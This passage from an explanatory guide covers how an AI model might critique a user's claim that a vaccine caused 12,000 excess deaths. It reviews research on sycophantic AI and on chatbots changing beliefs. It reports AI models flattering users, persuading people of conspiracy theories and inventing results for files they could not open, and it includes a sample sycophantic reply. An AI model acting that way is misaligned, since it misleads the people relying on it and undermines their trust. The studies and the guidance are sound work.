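Ignoring earlier evidence would be worse, because every new claim would start at even odds. Any analysis with a likelihood ratio of 3 would then make its conclusion 75% probable, even if decades of research contradicted it. A better safeguard is to base the prior on studies instead of announcements, and to count studies of the same data as one. The prior should also match the exact claim. Evidence that a vaccine doesn't kill one person per thousand doses is little help in judging whether it causes heart inflammation in a few young men in every 100,000. If people disagree about the prior, the assistant can show several. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior of 1% becomes 3%, 10% becomes 25% and 50% becomes 75%.

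A low prior is also a poor reason not to investigate a claim. The CDC postponed RotaShield while the evidence was still inconclusive, because the possible harm was serious and a short delay would do little harm. In Puerto Rico, the official toll of 64 counted deaths that someone had linked to the storm, so it was weak evidence about the total from the start. Checking it required only the death register.

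## Writing the critique, and how people respond to it

An assistant that finds a flaw in a claim has to explain it to the person who made the claim. Experiments suggest that people prefer replies that agree with them, and that such replies make them more confident whether or not they are right.

### How agreement affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on requests for personal advice. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human figure for the Reddit posts was zero.

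The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. (Their preprint of October 2025 had only two of them.) In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the effects of agreeable replies with those of critical ones:

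| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they considered the agreeable and critical models equally objective. The replies had the same effect on their view of the dispute whether or not the tone was warm, and regardless of who had supposedly written them.

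None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so the agreement may have raised people's confidence or the criticism may have lowered it. The experiments were also about quarrels, which differ greatly from death statistics because they rarely have a correct answer that someone can calculate.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and a chatbot then gave them another example. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points.

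When examples were chosen to contradict a person's guess, 14.1% of people found the rule, about half as many as with random examples. An assistant that looks for objections may therefore be less useful than one that shows a fair sample of the data.

Batista and Griffiths explain the overconfidence with Bayes' rule, and their argument applies to health data. Suppose a user believes that a vaccine raised deaths and asks for supporting examples. Assume that deaths rose in 80% of regions if the belief is true and in 50% if it is false. Each randomly chosen region with a rise then multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so ten in a row multiply them by about 110. But an assistant that searches for rises will find ten in either case, so its list should leave the odds unchanged. A user who treats the list as a random sample will become far too confident, even if the rest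 of their reasoning is correct.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a user checking their own analysis. Novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning models and did worse with a highly sycophantic assistant. Most participants did not notice the sycophancy.

### What changes people's minds

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by roughly 20% and had not recovered two months later, according to a passage quoted in Such Science's *short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

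Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

| What the AI did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| Aimed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Wrote replies about half as long | 13.8 |
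| Argued in what participants understood to be a debate | 11.9 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The chatbot without evidence still told people their theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy, but it had little effect. In a second experiment, one tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat on an unrelated topic.

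The differences among the four versions that used evidence are too small to interpret, because the first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 6 or 7 points or more. Both experiments measured belief only right after the chat. Most people also kept their theory. In the second experiment, the full conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it.

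The effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found it even when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are centuries old and often part of people's identity. But the conversations may not teach people to judge new claims for themselves, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in that skill.

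A user's change of mind is not evidence that the assistant was right, because a chatbot can just as easily persuade people of something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The standard model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants thought the arguments in favour were stronger and more informative than those against.

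Trials on vaccination have had weaker or less consistent results. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV). Compared with no message, government health materials raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. Three minutes with a chatbot raised it by 0.48, or by 0.33 if the chatbot's messages were short. After 45 days, only the government materials still had an effect (0.17), and no group reported more vaccinations than parents who received no message.

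A trial in China did find a change in behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 7.1% of parents given access to a chatbot for two weeks had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. The comparison group did not get a well-written leaflet, so the trial does not show whether the chatbot works better than one. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports that hesitant American parents' intention to vaccinate against measles, mumps and rubella rose, but this may not lead to vaccinations.

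### What applies to people defending their own analysis

Nobody appears to have run such a trial with people defending their own statistical work. The finding most likely to apply to them is that specific evidence changes minds far more than a verdict alone. Users also probably won't recognise flattery.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Someone who has spent months on a spreadsheet has more to lose than someone who vaguely remembers a documentary. The person with the spreadsheet has probably also heard the usual objections. In *Just the Facts*, people changed their minds less if they thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak.

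These studies also had a different aim. The conspiracy researchers counted any fall in belief as success, and those running the vaccine trials counted any rise in intention to vaccinate. But a user's claim built from a death register may be right, and a good critique should then leave them more confident in it. An assistant that used these persuasive techniques without first checking the claim would be steering the user, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

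### Checking the claim before replying

Suppose a user writes that deaths were 11.5% above the five-year average after a vaccine rollout, that people reported 1,500 deaths within 14 days of a dose, and that the vaccine therefore killed 12,000 people. The 11.5% figure is for the invented country with five baselines, which registered 116,000 deaths in 2022. The reports come from a database that several countries share and cover 10 million older people who had one dose each.

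1. Restate the claim as a question that names the population, the period and the outcome: how many people died in this country in 2022 who would have lived without the vaccine? The user can correct the question before the assistant spends time on it.
2. Reproduce the user's numbers by the user's own method. Here 116,000 − 104,000 = 12,000, which is 11.5%, so the arithmetic is correct. This step also exposes a mismatch. At a death rate of 4% a year, 10 million older people would have 400,000 deaths, over three times the national total, so the reports can't all come from this country.
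3. Write down what would support the claim and what would count against it. For example, the excess should stay near 12,000 when the baseline allows for the earlier rise in deaths, and deaths should rise first among the people who got the vaccine first. When Claude Code left such a rule out of its plan in the immigration experiment, it usually reached the verdict that the prompt favoured.
4. Correct each suspected error separately to see which one moves the answer most. Replacing the average with the trend removes 10,000 of the 12,000 deaths. If registrars have yet to enter 2% of December's deaths, adding them raises the excess by about 200. Leaving out the 1,500 reports changes nothing, because the user never used them to calculate the 12,000.
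5. Recompute the estimate with the largest error corrected, then try other reasonable methods. Here the trend and the two baselines that allow for ageing put the excess between 2,000 and 5,800.
6. Say which parts of the claim survive. The count is correct, and deaths exceeded the expected number by every method.
7. Name the data that would settle the rest. Here that means ages, dose dates and dates of death for vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

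Often the user can share only a screenshot or a few figures, but the assistant can still help. If the user reports 12,000 excess deaths, or 11.5%, the assistant can work out that about 12,000 / 0.115 = 104,000 deaths were expected and compare that with published yearly totals. It can give a conditional answer, such as "if deaths were already rising by 2,000 a year, the excess is about 2,000". It can also write a script for the user to run locally, which is better anyway when the records could identify people. The assistant should say plainly that it hasn't seen the data, since agents that couldn't open a file have invented results.

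Hiding the group labels helps an assistant interpret a comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because models have judged an invented drink by its name instead of its data. The assistant should hide them only after choosing the method and decision rule, since it can't choose a fair comparison without knowing that the treatment is a vaccine and that dying people tend to miss appointments.

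For national totals, which have no groups to hide, the assistant can number the years 1, 2, 3 and leave out the rollout date. The data may still be recognizable to a model, especially if they resemble a famous case.

### Three replies to the same message

A sycophantic reply might read:

> This is careful and important work. An 11.5% rise is enormous, and 1,500 deaths within two weeks of a dose point to the same cause. Two independent sources agree, so 12,000 is probably a conservative estimate. Would you like help turning this into an article?

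The assistant treats the reports as confirmation, although they come from a different population and would exist even if the vaccine were harmless. It also calls the estimate conservative without checking anything.

A dismissive reply might read:

> Correlation does not imply causation. Anyone can submit a report to these databases, and health agencies have repeatedly found the vaccine to be safe and effective. Claims like this are a common form of misinformation. Your doctor can discuss any concerns you have about vaccination.

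This is much like the chatbot that argued without evidence. It rejects the conclusion but gives the user no figure to check, and it never acknowledges that deaths were higher than expected.

A good reply might read:

> Your arithmetic is right. In 2022, 116,000 people died, which is 12,000 more than the 2015–2019 average. But I don't think there were 12,000 extra deaths, and these figures can't show how many the vaccine caused. Deaths were already rising by 2,000 a year before the rollout, so an average of earlier years is too low for 2022. Continuing the trend gives 114,000 expected deaths and an excess of about 2,000. Methods that allow for an ageing population give an excess of between 2,400 and 5,800. The 1,500 reports don't support the figure of 12,000. They come from several countries and cover 10 million older people, about 15,300 of whom would die in any 14 days, with or without a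 vaccine. None of this shows that the vaccine is safe. It could have caused all of the 2,000 extra deaths, or more if deaths from other causes fell. And because people report only some of the deaths that follow a dose, having fewer reports than expected deaths doesn't rule out harm. It would help to look next at deaths by age group, because a national total can hide a rise in one group. To test the vaccine itself, you would need dose dates and dates of death, including records for unvaccinated people. Does your statistics office publish any of these?

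The reply opens with the user's arithmetic because it is correct, and the user needs to know which parts of the work to keep. It is roughly 240 words long, a little more than the messages from the concise chatbot in *Just the Facts*, which averaged about 200.

### When to hold and when to revise

Suppose the user answers that the trend line is a trick to make 10,000 dead people disappear, and that the assistant is protecting the manufacturer. This contains an accusation but no new data and no fault in the calculation, so the estimate should stay the same. Repeating the first reply word for word is unlikely to help, though. The assistant can offer a test that doesn't require the user to trust it:

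> I can see why it looks like a trick, but we can test both methods on 2019, before the vaccine existed. Comparing 2019 with the average for 2015 to 2017 gives 6,000 extra deaths, which the vaccine can't have caused. A trend line through the same three years predicts 2019 correctly. That's why I still think 2,000 is much closer than 12,000, though deaths by age group could change my answer.

Users may like the assistant somewhat less if it holds firm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with several sets of instructions. One set required it to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, this version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions.

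In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the firmer version 3.73 out of 5 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model, and found it less respectful. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. A warm tone made no difference to people's judgement in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so it is probably safe for an assistant to be kind while it disagrees.

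Now suppose the user comes back with deaths by age from the statistics office. The assistant calculates expected deaths by applying the 2019 death rates to the 2022 population:

| Age | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Excess | P-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 6,500 | 6,600 | 100 | 1.5% |
| 50–74 | 31,500 | 35,800 | 4,300 | 13.7% |
| 75 and over | 75,600 | 73,600 | −2,000 | −2.6% |
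| All ages | 113,600 | 116,000 | 2,400 | 2.1% |

This is the kind of evidence that the assistant said could change its answer, and it does:

> These figures change my answer. The total I gave you hid a large rise in deaths among people aged 50 to 74, which needs an explanation. In that group, 4,300 more people died than expected, or about 5,200 more if death rates would otherwise have kept falling by 1% a year, as they sometimes do. The data still don't support 12,000 deaths, and they don't show the cause. A wave of infection, delayed treatment or the vaccine could each have raised deaths at these ages. Part of the rise could also come from having more 70-year-olds in the group than in 2019. Monthly deaths in five-year age bands would help us tell these explanations apart, especially if the vaccine reached each age band at a different time.

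The fall in deaths among the over-75s depends on the baseline. Someone who favours the vaccine could claim that it saved 2,000 people in that group. But if death rates would have fallen by 1% a year anyway, expected deaths in the group drop to about 73,400, and the fall becomes an excess of about 200 deaths. The rise among people aged 50 to 74 appears with both baselines, so it is the sounder finding.

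### How many flaws to list

A model can easily produce ten objections to any analysis, and a user who gets all ten may not see that only one matters. Longer lists are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each criticism independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a list of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one wrong criticism, compared with 19% for a list of two. A user who notices the mistake may reasonably doubt the rest.

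The evidence on length is limited. In *Just the Facts*, the shorter replies contained about a third fewer factual claims and were no less persuasive. Sehgal and colleagues tested two chatbots with parents. The one with short messages had the smaller effect at first, but only its effect remained after 15 days. Neither experiment varied how many flaws a critique pointed out.

But if the assistant mentions only the biggest flaw, the user may fix it, return with a new total and feel cheated when the assistant raises another objection it had held back. Leaving out a second flaw that could overturn the result would also come close to what OpenAI calls lying by omission. A sensible compromise is to explain the one or two errors that change the verdict, then list any others in a sentence with their approximate sizes, including errors that made the user's figure too low. Someone about to submit a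 paper needs the complete list, ordered by how much each error changes the answer.

### Helping to publish a claim that looks wrong

The user may still want help with an article announcing 12,000 deaths. The assistant has good reasons not to refuse outright. The user can publish without its help, publication lets people with better data respond, and the assistant might be mistaken. An assistant that refused to help with anything that contradicted an official death toll would have turned away the reporters who found 1,052 excess deaths after Hurricane Maria.

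The main reason for caution is that the article might persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, this instruction reduced the rise in belief to 4.8 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. But even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by 8.2 points. The model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. For example, "Deaths ran 11.5% above the five-year average after the rollout" is true but can mislead without context.

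Checking each sentence for accuracy is therefore not enough. The assistant can help with an article in which the user gives the trend estimate beside their own and says that the cause is unknown. It can suggest a headline that stays accurate when people share it without the article, such as "Deaths at ages 50 to 74 were 14% higher than expected. Why?" If the user insists on stating as fact that the vaccine killed 12,000 people, the assistant should decline to write that sentence and say so, rather than quietly weaken the draft.

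A one-sided brief is easier to justify for a debate than for a social media post, because a debate audience knows that someone will argue the other side. In the experiments, a tailored correction straight after the conversation more than reversed the false beliefs, but few readers of a viral post will get one.

### When a user needs medical advice

A user who asks about myocarditis rates may have developed chest pain a couple of days after a second vaccine dose. Background rates can't show what is causing one person's symptoms. Chest pain, breathlessness or a pounding heart after a vaccination calls for urgent medical care, and the assistant should say this before it discusses any data.

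Users who are deciding about their own next dose, or about stopping a medicine, also need a doctor or pharmacist who knows their history. The assistant can help them prepare by giving the risks for their age and sex, with and without the vaccine, and suggesting questions to ask. This kind of conversation may lead more people to seek advice. In the Chinese trial, 49.1% of parents with access to the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of those without access.

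A bereaved user may want to know whether a vaccine killed their father. National figures can't show that, but the doctor who certified the death can explain their reasoning, and a post-mortem, if there was one, may have looked for heart inflammation. The family can also file an adverse-event report.

None of this applies to a user who has only asked whether a baseline is sound. Telling that person to see a doctor, as the dismissive reply does, leaves the question unanswered and implies that anyone who asks about vaccine deaths must be anxious about their own health.
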